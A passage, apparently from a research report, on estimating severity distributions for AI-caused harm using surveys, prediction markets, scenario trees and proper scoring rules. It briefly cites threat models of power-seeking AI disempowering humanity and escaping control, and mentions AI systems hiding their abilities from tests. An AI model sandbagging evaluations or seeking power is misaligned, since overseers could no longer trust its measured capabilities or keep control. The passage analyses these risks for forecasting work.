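| At least 100 million | 16% | 44% |
| At least 1 billion | 7% | |

These answers never rise with severity, so they form a proper exceedance curve. The last column shows its shape more clearly. The straight line through the Wave 9 figures implies that a disaster that reaches one threshold always has a 62% chance of reaching the next. Manifold's traders gave a disaster with 1,000 deaths about that chance of reaching 10,000, but a higher chance of reaching each threshold after that, up to 100 million deaths. They seem to have had two kinds of disaster in mind, accidents with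 limited damage and disasters that nobody can stop.

The prices imply at least 79 million expected deaths, 70 million of which come from the 7% chance of a billion or more. Changing that 7% by one percentage point would shift the expected toll by at least nine million. Yet these markets attract little trading. The one for ten million deaths had nine traders, so one person with a strong opinion could have moved the price a lot.

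A market with bins can't give inconsistent probabilities for different thresholds, as separate questions can. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* divides 100% among six ranges of harm that an AI system might cause within three days by 2027. Its three traders put 64% on the lowest bin and 5% on at least 100,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The page shows an expected harm of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. The five lower bins can contribute at most about 6,000 deaths or $6 billion, so nearly all of the expected harm comes from the 5% in the top bin and the amount the site assumes for that bin, which has no upper limit.

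Questions about extinction attract many more traders. In June 2026, Manifold's market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 had 814 traders and a price of 14%, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. That price is nearly three times the 5% probability that the median LEAP expert gave to an AI catastrophe by the same year, even though the threshold for a catastrophe is only a tenth as many deaths.

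Some forecasters have also estimated the chance of a million deaths, which Wave 9 left open. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave a probability of 9.7%, apparently for AI killing a million people within ten years. One member reached an answer by multiplying a 40% chance of superintelligence in that period by a 70% chance that it would kill a million people. Another reported going back and forth between 0.2% and 20%. The six members' answers ranged from 1% to 40%. The published figure is their geometric mean, and it depends heavily on that choice, since their arithmetic mean is 17.3%.

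Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* gives a 15% chance of a million deaths before 2040 and 36% before 2050, as of February 2026. This market is also small, and it counts only actions that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted. All of these direct answers are higher than the 8% from the straight line, even though most have earlier deadlines. This may be another sign that the line is too low, but people who bet on AI disasters may worry about them more than LEAP's experts do.

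### How much money counts as a death

A threshold that can be met by either deaths or damage implies a rate of exchange between them, which is the amount of damage divided by the number of deaths.

| Question | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT panel, catastrophic level | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Manifold, harm within three days | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
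| AIRO, one intermediate threshold | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| LEAP Wave 9, lower threshold | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |

The highest rate is 20,000 times the lowest. Some question writers chose their rate deliberately. For example, Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* explicitly counts each death as $10 million of damage. Others probably picked two round numbers that sounded serious.

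The rate affects what kind of event a forecaster is likely to have in mind. Both surveys use a threshold of $100 billion, but Wave 9 pairs it with 50 deaths and the MIT panel's survey pairs it with a million. In Wave 9, the death threshold is much easier to meet than the money threshold, so many events would probably qualify through deaths. A single crash of an AI-controlled passenger plane could be enough. For the MIT panel, the money threshold was much easier to meet.

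The ratio of damage to deaths can change even within a series. Between the two Metaculus questions, the death threshold rises tenfold while the damage threshold rises two hundredfold. The fall from 80% to 40% is therefore hard to interpret as the slope of a curve, because we don't know whether forecasters were thinking about deaths or damage.

### Why the panels disagree

Wave 9 also asked when an event at the lower threshold would happen, if it happened at all. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying the experts' 62% chance of such an event by 25% gives an overall chance of about 15% by 2031, and the same calculation for superforecasters gives 17.5%. These figures are rough, since multiplying two medians doesn't necessarily give the median of the product. If the experts meant the 25% as the overall chance by 2031,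 there would be less to explain.

The MIT panel gave an average probability of 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030. This is higher than LEAP's figure, but it should have been lower because any event with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage also meets LEAP's threshold, LEAP's period is slightly longer, and dangerous capabilities is only one of 24 risks. Several things might have caused the difference, and some could explain all of it.

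LEAP reports medians and the MIT panel reports means. This could explain the whole gap between their figures, because a few very high answers can pull a mean well above the median. The confidence interval for the MIT figure suggests that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. If the answers followed a beta distribution (a standard curve for quantities between 0% and 100%) with the panel's mean and this standard deviation, their median would be about 11%, which is below LEAP's 15%.

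The MIT panel's 21.5% assumes no new AI-specific safeguards. With pragmatic mitigations, the panel's average was 12%. LEAP's experts did not assume that there would be no new safeguards, and they gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Someone who expects a moderate policy response would give an answer between the MIT panel's two figures.

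*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, points out that the collapse of democratic norms or privacy could also count as catastrophic in the MIT survey. LEAP asked about democratic backsliding in a separate question, so the 62% doesn't include it.

**Events and totals.** LEAP asked about a single event, while some MIT experts added up losses over five years. Cybercrime losses accumulate quickly. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, which comes to roughly $170 billion from 2026 through 2030. AI is responsible for only part of this, and much of it would belong to MIT's categories for fraud and cyberattacks, so adding up losses is a weaker explanation for the forecasts about dangerous capabilities.

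The same ambiguity affects death counts. Another Manifold question, about 1,000 deaths from AI by 2035, would count the accumulated deaths from a large fleet of self-driving cars, even if the cars were safer than human drivers.

The MIT survey's format could have raised its averages for the worst level. Anyone who spread the points evenly over the five levels gave 20% to the worst one. The averages for many other risks were well below 20%, so most people didn't do this, but even a few such answers would raise a low average.

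MIT's experts may be more worried than LEAP's, since each rated only their own specialties. Metaculus gives this explanation some support. Its forecast of 40% by 2032 is more than twice LEAP's 15% by 2031, even though its question has a stricter threshold and covers only malfunctions. Metaculus normally reports a median, doesn't assume an absence of safeguards, and didn't offer five bins, so the first, second and fifth explanations don't apply. People who choose to forecast AI malfunctions may be unusually worried about them. Or the two questions may differ in how large a role AI must play for an event to count, so that a failure with several causes could count under one and not the other.

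A survey could separate most of these causes by giving the same people both sets of wording in random order and reporting means as well as medians. Asking about deaths and damage separately would also give two exceedance curves with clear units, and the value for a million deaths would no longer have to be estimated from a graph.

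## How does a scenario tree yield a distribution of harm?

In surveys and prediction markets with rising thresholds, people directly estimate how likely each amount of harm is. A forecaster can also derive these probabilities from the events that would lead to the harm. A scenario tree shows those events in order, and each branch has a conditional probability, which is the probability of that event given everything earlier on the path. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of reaching its end. If each end has a range of harm, combining the ranges and their probabilities gives an exceedance curve.

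### A small tree

Suppose a forecaster wants a severity distribution for deaths caused by AI systems that escape human control before 2050. In this invented example, the tree has three questions:

1. Does an AI system escape human control and kill people? (20%)
2. If so, do people regain control within a few days? (75%)
3. If not, do they ever regain it? (60%)

| End | Path | Probability | Deaths |
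|---|---|---|---|
| No deadly escape | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Control regained within days | 20% × 75% | 15% | 10 to 10,000 |
| Control regained later | 20% × 25% × 60% | 3% | 10,000 to 100 million |
| Control never regained | 20% × 25% × 40% | 2% | 1 million to 8 billion |

To get a curve, the forecaster spreads each end's probability over its range of deaths, here evenly on a logarithmic scale. The chance of at least a million deaths then includes the full 2% from the last range and 1.5% from the third, for a total of 3.5%. The third range contributes half its probability because two of its four tenfold steps are above a million. If the forecaster instead labelled the last end "doom" and the others "no doom", the tree would give a single figure of 2%.

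| At least this many deaths | Regained within days | Regained later | Never regained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 3% | 2% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| 1 million | 0% | 1.5% | 2% | 3.5% |
| 100 million | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

More than 40% of the chance of a million deaths comes from an endpoint where people regain control, which the simpler tree would have counted as "no doom". The expected number of deaths is about 18 million, and nearly all of that comes from the last endpoint.

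Adding up the ends by hand becomes impractical when a tree has dozens of branches. A computer can instead run through the tree many times, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picks a branch at random at every fork, according to the probabilities, and then picks a death toll from the range at the end it reaches. In 100,000 runs of this tree, about 3,500 should have at least a million deaths. Estimating the probability of rare outcomes reliably takes many runs. In only 1,000 runs, about five should reach a billion deaths, but chance could easily make it two or eight.

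### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known tree for AI catastrophe has only one bad end. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), assigned probabilities to a chain of premises about highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power would help them carry those plans out. The premises are that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
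2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still seem worth using.
4. Some systems in use will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%, which he later revised to about 10%. If any premise fails, the result counts as no catastrophe of this kind, however much harm there has been.

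The last three premises could allow for degrees of harm. For example, if each of the six premises has a probability of about 61%, the probability that all six hold is 5%. The probability that the first four hold is 13.6%, and that the first five hold is 8.2%. So there is a 5.4% chance that the first four hold but the fifth fails, meaning that AI systems seek power in high-impact ways but don't disempower humanity. This is slightly more than the chance of existential catastrophe. That branch could include anything from costly sabotage to a war that kills millions, so it needs its own range of harm.

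The sixth premise turns a question about severity into a yes-or-no question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) divides the early part of the argument differently, with a separate claim that some AI systems will know they are AI systems. But it also treats disempowerment and existential catastrophe as two steps. Someone could replace the last step with several outcomes, such as extinction, survival in misery, and survival in comfort without self-government. The first five probabilities would stay the same.

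### Models of AI misuse

Researchers at SaferAI and other organizations have built more detailed trees for cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each kind, they estimated expected yearly damage in dollars:

$$\text{damage per year} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

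Small changes in several factors can multiply into a large change in expected damage. Suppose 50 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage triples to $30 million.

The method has six steps, which Murray and colleagues describe in their companion paper on methodology:

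1. Choose a set of scenarios. Combining lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave about 560 possibilities, which the researchers cut to nine by looking for common, realistic attacks that AI might make easier.
2. Break each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate, including the stages an attacker has to complete.
3. Estimate the factors without AI, using past incidents and expert review.
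4. Choose tests of AI ability that are relevant to each factor.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

To check the third step, the researchers secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities they gave one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the check involved only one reviewer.

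For the fifth step, nine cybersecurity experts used the IDEA protocol, but they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates, each with a range. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used five simulated experts, each of them Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a different invented career.

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected damage fell for espionage by top state hackers and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimates without AI had wide, lopsided ranges, with some chance of very high values. The simulated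 experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. Losing the very high values lowered the average, which explains part of the apparent fall in risk.

In the ransomware scenario, which human experts also assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Their distributions had heavier tails as AI ability rose, but the simulated experts' did not, so the results for the other eight scenarios may understate extreme losses.

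### Why expected harm hides the tail

The simulations produce a distribution of expected damage. Each run picks one value for every factor and multiplies them to get an average yearly loss. The spread between runs shows how unsure the experts are about that average, not how much losses would vary from year to year.

Suppose the forecaster is certain of every branch probability in the small tree and of the average death toll at the end of each path. A simulation of expected harm would give 18 million deaths in every run, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of no deaths and a 0.5% chance of more than a billion.

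Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when rare, huge losses make up much of the harm, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. In the cyber paper, they say decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm will exceed a given amount, rather than the expected harm. To estimate that probability, the simulation would need a second stage that draws the number of successful attacks and the damage from each one. They also warn against basing decisions on their current numbers, which they consider illustrative.

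### How often, and how large

Insurers already model losses in these two parts. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose doing the same for AI catastrophes, starting from a formula called a compound Poisson process:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

Here $N(t)$ is the number of events up to time $t$, $Z_i$ is the loss from event $i$, and $X(t)$ is the total loss. In the simplest version, events happen independently at a constant average rate, and each loss is a separate draw from the same distribution. A scenario tree that branches from an event into its possible consequences can supply that distribution.

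Modeling the frequency of events separately from their size makes it possible to distinguish hazards that have the same expected loss. Suppose one hazard causes ten accidents a year that kill 100 people each, and another causes a disaster that kills a million people once every thousand years on average. Both have an expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Over a decade, the first hazard kills about 10,000 people, while the second has a 99% chance of killing nobody and a 1% chance of killing at least a million. The same model gives probabilities for both the largest single event and the total toll, whereas some experts in the MIT survey had to choose between the two.

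The simplest version fits some AI risks badly. Extinction can happen only once, and a first disaster could lead to rules that make a second less likely. Changes in AI could also make the rate of disasters rise quickly. Carpenter and colleagues allow new kinds of risk to start at different times, but still assume that each has a constant rate once it starts.

A harder problem is that the analyst has to think of an event before estimating its frequency or size. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. They want one team to write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters to estimate how likely each story is and how much it would cost. The teams would repeat this regularly, moving more events from the unimagined group to the imagined one. American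 insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological attack in Atlanta, with a specified street corner and wind direction.

The paper proves that analysts who rely mainly on past events will underestimate expected losses. If imagined catastrophes have an expected cost of $10 billion a year and these analysts account for only 30% of that, their estimate is $7 billion too low. But the proof assumes that the underwriters are right on average. Detailed stories can seem more probable than they are, so the underwriters could instead overestimate losses. Carpenter and colleagues consider that estimates may be overanxious, and argue that spelling out each step helps to show when a story is implausible. They also want the underwriters to work independently of the people who write the stories.

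### Early events that would change a forecast

Trees can also show which events should change a forecast before any catastrophe happens. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. The interviewees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible earlier events that would greatly change their estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the events were and how each would affect their own estimate of the extinction risk.

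The estimates have to fit together. If $U$ is extinction and $C$ is the earlier event, then

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U \mid C) + P(\text{not } C)\,P(U \mid \text{not } C)$$

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of a deadly AI incident that governments fail to deal with, and puts the probability of extinction at 11% if that happens and 1% if it doesn't. The overall probability of extinction is then 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%. If the forecaster had earlier put the overall probability at 5%, they would need to revise at least one of these estimates.

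McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. An event that would change the estimate greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low. The highest-scoring question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. The next was whether AI systems would deprive many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Questions from the interviews that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites. For later dates, the ratio was similar but not statistically significant.

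The top two events are themselves serious harms, so their probabilities would belong in a severity distribution. The conditional forecasts show how the far end of that distribution should move if one of them happens. The study used these forecasts only for a yes-or-no question about extinction. Asking the same forecasters about a million and a billion deaths as well would show whether an early disaster should raise the whole curve or only part of it.

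The results come from a few people with strong prior views. The experts were very worried about AI, and the superforecasters were fairly sceptical. The superforecasters got more information from questions about concrete harms, while the experts also valued questions about whether AI systems were aligned. The method takes a lot of work, and the researchers suggest shorter interviews that ask each person for only one or two questions.

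### Do long chains make the total too low?

A common objection to trees like Carlsmith's is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the final probability too low. If an analyst assigns 80% to every step because it feels like a cautious way of saying "probably", the result depends on how finely they divide the scenario. Three steps give 51%, six give 26% and ten give 11%.

Dividing a step into smaller parts shouldn't change the total probability if the estimates are right. If a step has a 51% chance and the analyst divides it into three equally likely parts, each should get about 80%, given that the parts before it have already happened. People who forget this condition will give answers that are too low. The analyst can check for this by asking for the total directly and comparing it with the product, or by reversing the tree. If a good outcome needs six things to go right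 and each gets 80%, the chance of a bad outcome is 74%. Someone whose original tree gave 26% for the same bad outcome hasn't yet settled on a probability.

Murray and colleagues point out that dividing a step into smaller ones makes it easier to estimate and shows where safeguards would help most. But an expert who judges a large step as a whole may allow for routes that the smaller steps leave out. Murray and colleagues therefore stop dividing a step when choosing its parts would add more error than the division removes.

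Missing branches are a related problem. Carlsmith notes that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in ways other than power-seeking, so he didn't intend his 5% as the total risk from AI. The remedy is to add a branch for unlisted scenarios, equivalent to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" entry. If two independent routes to a disaster each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 19%, and adding a 5% chance of an unlisted route raises it to 23%. Murray and colleagues know about this correction but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. The extra branch needs both a probability and a range of harm, probably a wide one.

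Steps may also depend on each other in ways the tree doesn't show. Suppose attackers will make either 100 or 300 attempts, and either 2% or 6% will succeed, with each value equally likely. If the two are unrelated, the expected number of successes is 8, and the worst case of 18 has a 25% chance. But if easy targets attract more attackers, so that both numbers are high or both are low, the expected number is 10 and the worst case has a 50% chance. Murray and colleagues don't model this link, but they describe another dependence that could affect every scenario at once. If tests underestimate what AI systems can do, perhaps because the systems hide their abilities, all the risk estimates will be too low.

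### The dispute over 1.6%

A different argument is that people who multiply their best guesses *overestimate* the risk. An essay entered in a 2022 contest surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, asking for their probabilities at each step of a chain based on Carlsmith's. It then built 5,000 artificial chains, drawing each step's probability at random from the answers for that step. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and a high answer at another step can't make up for it, because no probability can be above 100%. About half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% of them gave a risk of 50% or more. The essay's headline estimate was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds from all the chains.

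The lopsided distribution is a useful finding, but 1.6% is hard to defend as the overall probability of catastrophe. If the chains represent possible states of the world, the overall probability is their ordinary average, which was 9.65%. The riskiest chains alone contribute at least 5% × 50% = 2.5%, which already exceeds 1.6%. When commenters raised this objection, the author replied that the geometric mean is a reasonable way to pool forecasts, and that the distribution matters more than any average.

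Mixing different people's answers is also questionable. Someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about others, and the artificial chains break up these patterns. In response to a comment, the author also calculated the results with each person's answers kept together:

| | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
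| Ordinary average | 9.65% | 17.3% |

The same survey can therefore give anything from 1.6% to 17.3%, depending on two choices the analyst makes. When the author dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

Every chain leads to the same bad outcome and only its probability varies, so the spread of these chains is not a severity distribution. But a tree with ranges of harm at its ends could have the same problems. Murray and colleagues avoid the mixing problem by taking all the factors in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates of frequency, success and damage are used together. This matters most for the tail, which depends on several high values occurring in the same run.

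## How can a forecast of severity be scored?

Surveys, markets and scenario trees can give very different severity distributions for AI. Comparing forecasts with later events can show which forecasters and methods deserve trust. A scoring rule makes this comparison by turning a forecast and an outcome into a number. The scores described here are penalties, so lower is better. Unlike Cooke's accuracy score, which needs a batch of seed questions, they can be calculated for a single forecast.

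### Rules that reward honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating their true beliefs. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance, and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the rule rewards forecasters for reporting a small risk as zero.

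The Brier score squares the distance, which is enough to fix the problem. If $q$ is the forecaster's true belief and $p$ is the stated forecast, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$.

Prizes can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. Suppose 100 forecasters all believe that an event has a 10% chance, and only the best score wins. If everyone is honest, they all tie and each has a 1% chance of the prize. A forecaster who says 100% instead wins outright if the event happens, which raises their chance of the prize to 10%. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) warns that rewards for finishing in the top few places, including reputation, create this incentive to exaggerate. It suggests paying a whole group in proportion to its joint Brier score,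 or keeping the winners anonymous.

### Scores for several levels of harm

For a forecast that divides probability among $K$ levels of harm, let $p_k$ be the probability of level $k$, and let $o_k$ be 1 for the level that occurs and 0 for the others. Three common proper rules are

$$\text{logarithmic score} = -\ln p_j, \text{ where } j \text{ is the level that occurs}$$

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - o_k)^2$$

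$$\text{ranked probability score} = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} (P_k - O_k)^2$$

where $P_k$ and $O_k$ are running totals of $p_k$ and $o_k$ from the lowest level up to level $k$.

Suppose there are five severity levels and level 4 occurs. Forecast A was (0, 0, 0.35, 0.30, 0.35) and forecast B was (0.35, 0.35, 0, 0.30, 0). Both gave level 4 a 30% chance, so both have a logarithmic score of $-\ln 0.30 \approx 1.20$. Their Brier scores are also equal, at 0.7² + 0.35² + 0.35² = 0.735. Neither score reflects that the rest of A's probability was on the levels next to level 4, while the rest of B's was two and three levels away.

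The ranked probability score reflects this difference because it sums the Brier scores for a series of yes-or-no questions with rising thresholds.

| Question | A | B | Outcome | A's penalty | B's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least level 2? | 100% | 65% | Yes | 0 | 0.1225 |
| At least level 3? | 100% | 30% | Yes | 0 | 0.49 |
| At least level 4? | 65% | 30% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.49 |
| Level 5? | 35% | 0% | No | 0.1225 | 0 |
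| Total | | | | 0.245 | 1.1025 |

Sensitivity to distance is useful when a near miss would have led to nearly the right preparations. A government acting on forecast A would have planned for a serious disaster, while one acting on B would probably have planned for a small one. Sensitivity to distance is less useful when people disagree about the order of the levels. If a scale puts permanent dictatorship one level below extinction, the ranked score counts a forecast of the first as nearly right when the second happens. The score also weights every threshold equally, so it penalizes confusing a negligible harm with a minor one as much as confusing a severe harm with a catastrophe.

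The logarithmic score has a different advantage for rare disasters, which is that it separates small probabilities more sharply. If a catastrophe happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 on that yes-or-no question, and one who gave it a one-in-a-million chance gets 1.00. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 13.8. But a forecaster who said zero gets an infinite penalty, so one careless answer can outweigh a long record of good forecasts.

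### Scores for a whole curve

With a continuous scale such as deaths, the ranked score becomes the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int (F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\})^2 \, dz$$

$F(z)$ is the forecast probability that harm will be at most $z$, $y$ is the actual harm, and the bold 1 is one if $y$ is at most $z$ and zero otherwise. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the score as the Brier score summed over every possible threshold.

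The analyst's choice of scale for $z$ determines which part of the curve matters most. The next table shows the penalties for two forecasts if nobody dies. The logarithmic scale counts tenfold steps from one death upward.

| Forecast | Penalty on a linear scale | Penalty on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 10,000 deaths, otherwise none | 2,500 | 1 |
| 1% chance of a billion deaths, otherwise none | 100,000 | 0.0009 |

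The second forecast looks forty times worse on the linear scale but about a thousand times better on the logarithmic scale. Both versions are proper, so neither gives forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. But a linear ranking of forecasters mostly reflects their views about enormous disasters, while a logarithmic ranking gives much more weight to ordinary accidents.

If experts give only quantiles, an analyst can score each one by penalizing overestimates and underestimates at different rates. For a 95% quantile, each death above the stated number adds 19 times as much to the penalty as each death below it. A forecaster's expected penalty is then lowest when the stated number is one that the toll has a 5% chance of exceeding.

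### Judging forecasters only on disasters

After a disaster, people look for whoever predicted it. Lerch and colleagues cite economists who became famous for foreseeing the 2008 financial crisis. They also describe the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court sentenced six scientists and an official to six years in prison each for failing to warn the public, though the scientists were eventually acquitted.

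Scoring forecasts only on the disasters that happen rewards alarmists, even when the aim is to find out who predicts disasters well. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, and demonstrated it with 10,000 simulated outcomes drawn from a bell curve. The "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome. A second knew only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" had the perfect forecaster's information but always shifted the forecast upward by two and a half times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

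| Forecaster | Average CRPS, all outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes only | All outcomes, high thresholds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all outcomes but beats even the perfect forecaster on the highest 5%. This effect disappears when outcomes are easy to predict, because the perfect forecaster can then predict the extremes, but AI disasters are unlikely to be that predictable.

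The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of American inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. When they kept only the quarters with the highest inflation, all four models seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

A formula shows how far someone should distort a forecast under such a system. If the analyst multiplies a proper score by a weight $w(y)$ that depends on the outcome, and the forecaster's true distribution is $g$, the best distribution to report is

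$$f(y) = \frac{w(y)\,g(y)}{\int w(z)\,g(z)\,dz}$$

The expert in the opening example gives a 90% chance to no deaths, 9% to the loss of a fifth of humanity and 1% to extinction. If the analyst will score the forecast only after a catastrophe, the expert's best strategy is to report a 90% chance of losing a fifth of humanity and a 10% chance of extinction. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that this exaggeration goes unpenalized because nobody checks the forecast in the years when nothing happens.

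Grouping cases by forecast avoids the bias. For example, an analyst can collect every event that a forecaster gave a 5% chance and check whether about one in twenty happened.

Another remedy is to weight the thresholds and still score every outcome. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

$$\int w(z)\,(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\})^2 \, dz$$

If $w(z)$ is 1 above a high threshold and 0 below it, the score evaluates only the upper part of the curve, in quiet years as well as disastrous ones. This score is proper. The last column of the table shows the results, and the extremist again does worst.

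This repair works poorly if the threshold is so high that no outcome reaches it. The score then depends only on the forecasts, and the forecast with the thinner tail gets the better score. In the opening example, one expert gave extinction a 1% chance and the other gave it 9%. If nobody dies and the score covers only losses above a quarter of humanity, the second expert's penalty is 81 times as large. Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in a simulation with a heavy-tailed true distribution. With 100 observations, raising the threshold made their tests more likely to favour a forecast whose tail was too thin. They conclude that weighted scores have only a limited advantage over ordinary ones for telling good forecasts from bad.

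### What no score can show about a tail

Some questions about the tail cannot be scored reliably by any rule, even with unlimited data. Brehmer and Strokorb prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) that no formula can always reward people for truthfully stating the worst outcome they consider possible.

Suppose a forecaster is nearly sure that AI accidents can't kill more than 1,000 people, but gives a tiny probability to a theory that one could kill everyone. By their beliefs, the worst case is eight billion deaths, however small that probability is. But expected penalties change only gradually as the probability changes. If a formula gives "1,000" a lower expected penalty than "eight billion" when the forecaster is certain of the 1,000-death limit, it must still do so when the chance that the limit is wrong is small enough.

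Even when forecasters give a whole distribution, a scoring rule may barely penalize a serious error in the tail. Suppose the true distribution stops at a million deaths, and a forecaster moves one ten-thousandth of the probability to extinction. This raises expected deaths by about 800,000, but raises the expected Brier penalty at any threshold above a million by only (1/10,000)², or one in a hundred million. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that all proper scoring rules share this weakness. If heavier-tailed forecasts are allowed, some will have expected scores arbitrarily close to the true distribution's.

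The theorem still allows us to score less extreme features of the tail, such as a high quantile or the probability of exceeding a stated threshold. This may be enough for deaths from AI, because the toll can't exceed the world's population, and the probabilities of more than a million, a hundred million and a few billion deaths cover most of what we want to know. The practical obstacle is the number of cases needed to score these probabilities, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) still lists both problems among the limits of its method.

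### How little a quiet year tells us

Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 0.1%.

| | Penalty for 1% | Penalty for 0.1% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score, quiet year | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.000099 |
| Logarithmic score, quiet year | 0.0101 | 0.0010 | 0.0090 |
| Brier score, catastrophe | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.018 |
| Logarithmic score, catastrophe | 4.61 | 6.91 | 2.30 |

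A quiet year gives the lower forecast a slightly better score but hardly any evidence that it is right. The probability of a quiet year is 99.9% under one forecast and 99% under the other, so someone who thought them equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a 50.2% chance. If the risk is constant, it would take about 254 quiet years to reach odds of ten to one in its favor, and a single catastrophe would bring the odds back to even.

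### Outcomes that nobody could score

A forecast of extinction could not be scored even if extinction happened, because nobody would be left to score it. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares this to asking an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and paying for the forecast at the end of the quarter. The employee will get nothing if the firm fails, so they maximize their expected pay by answering zero, whatever the real risk.

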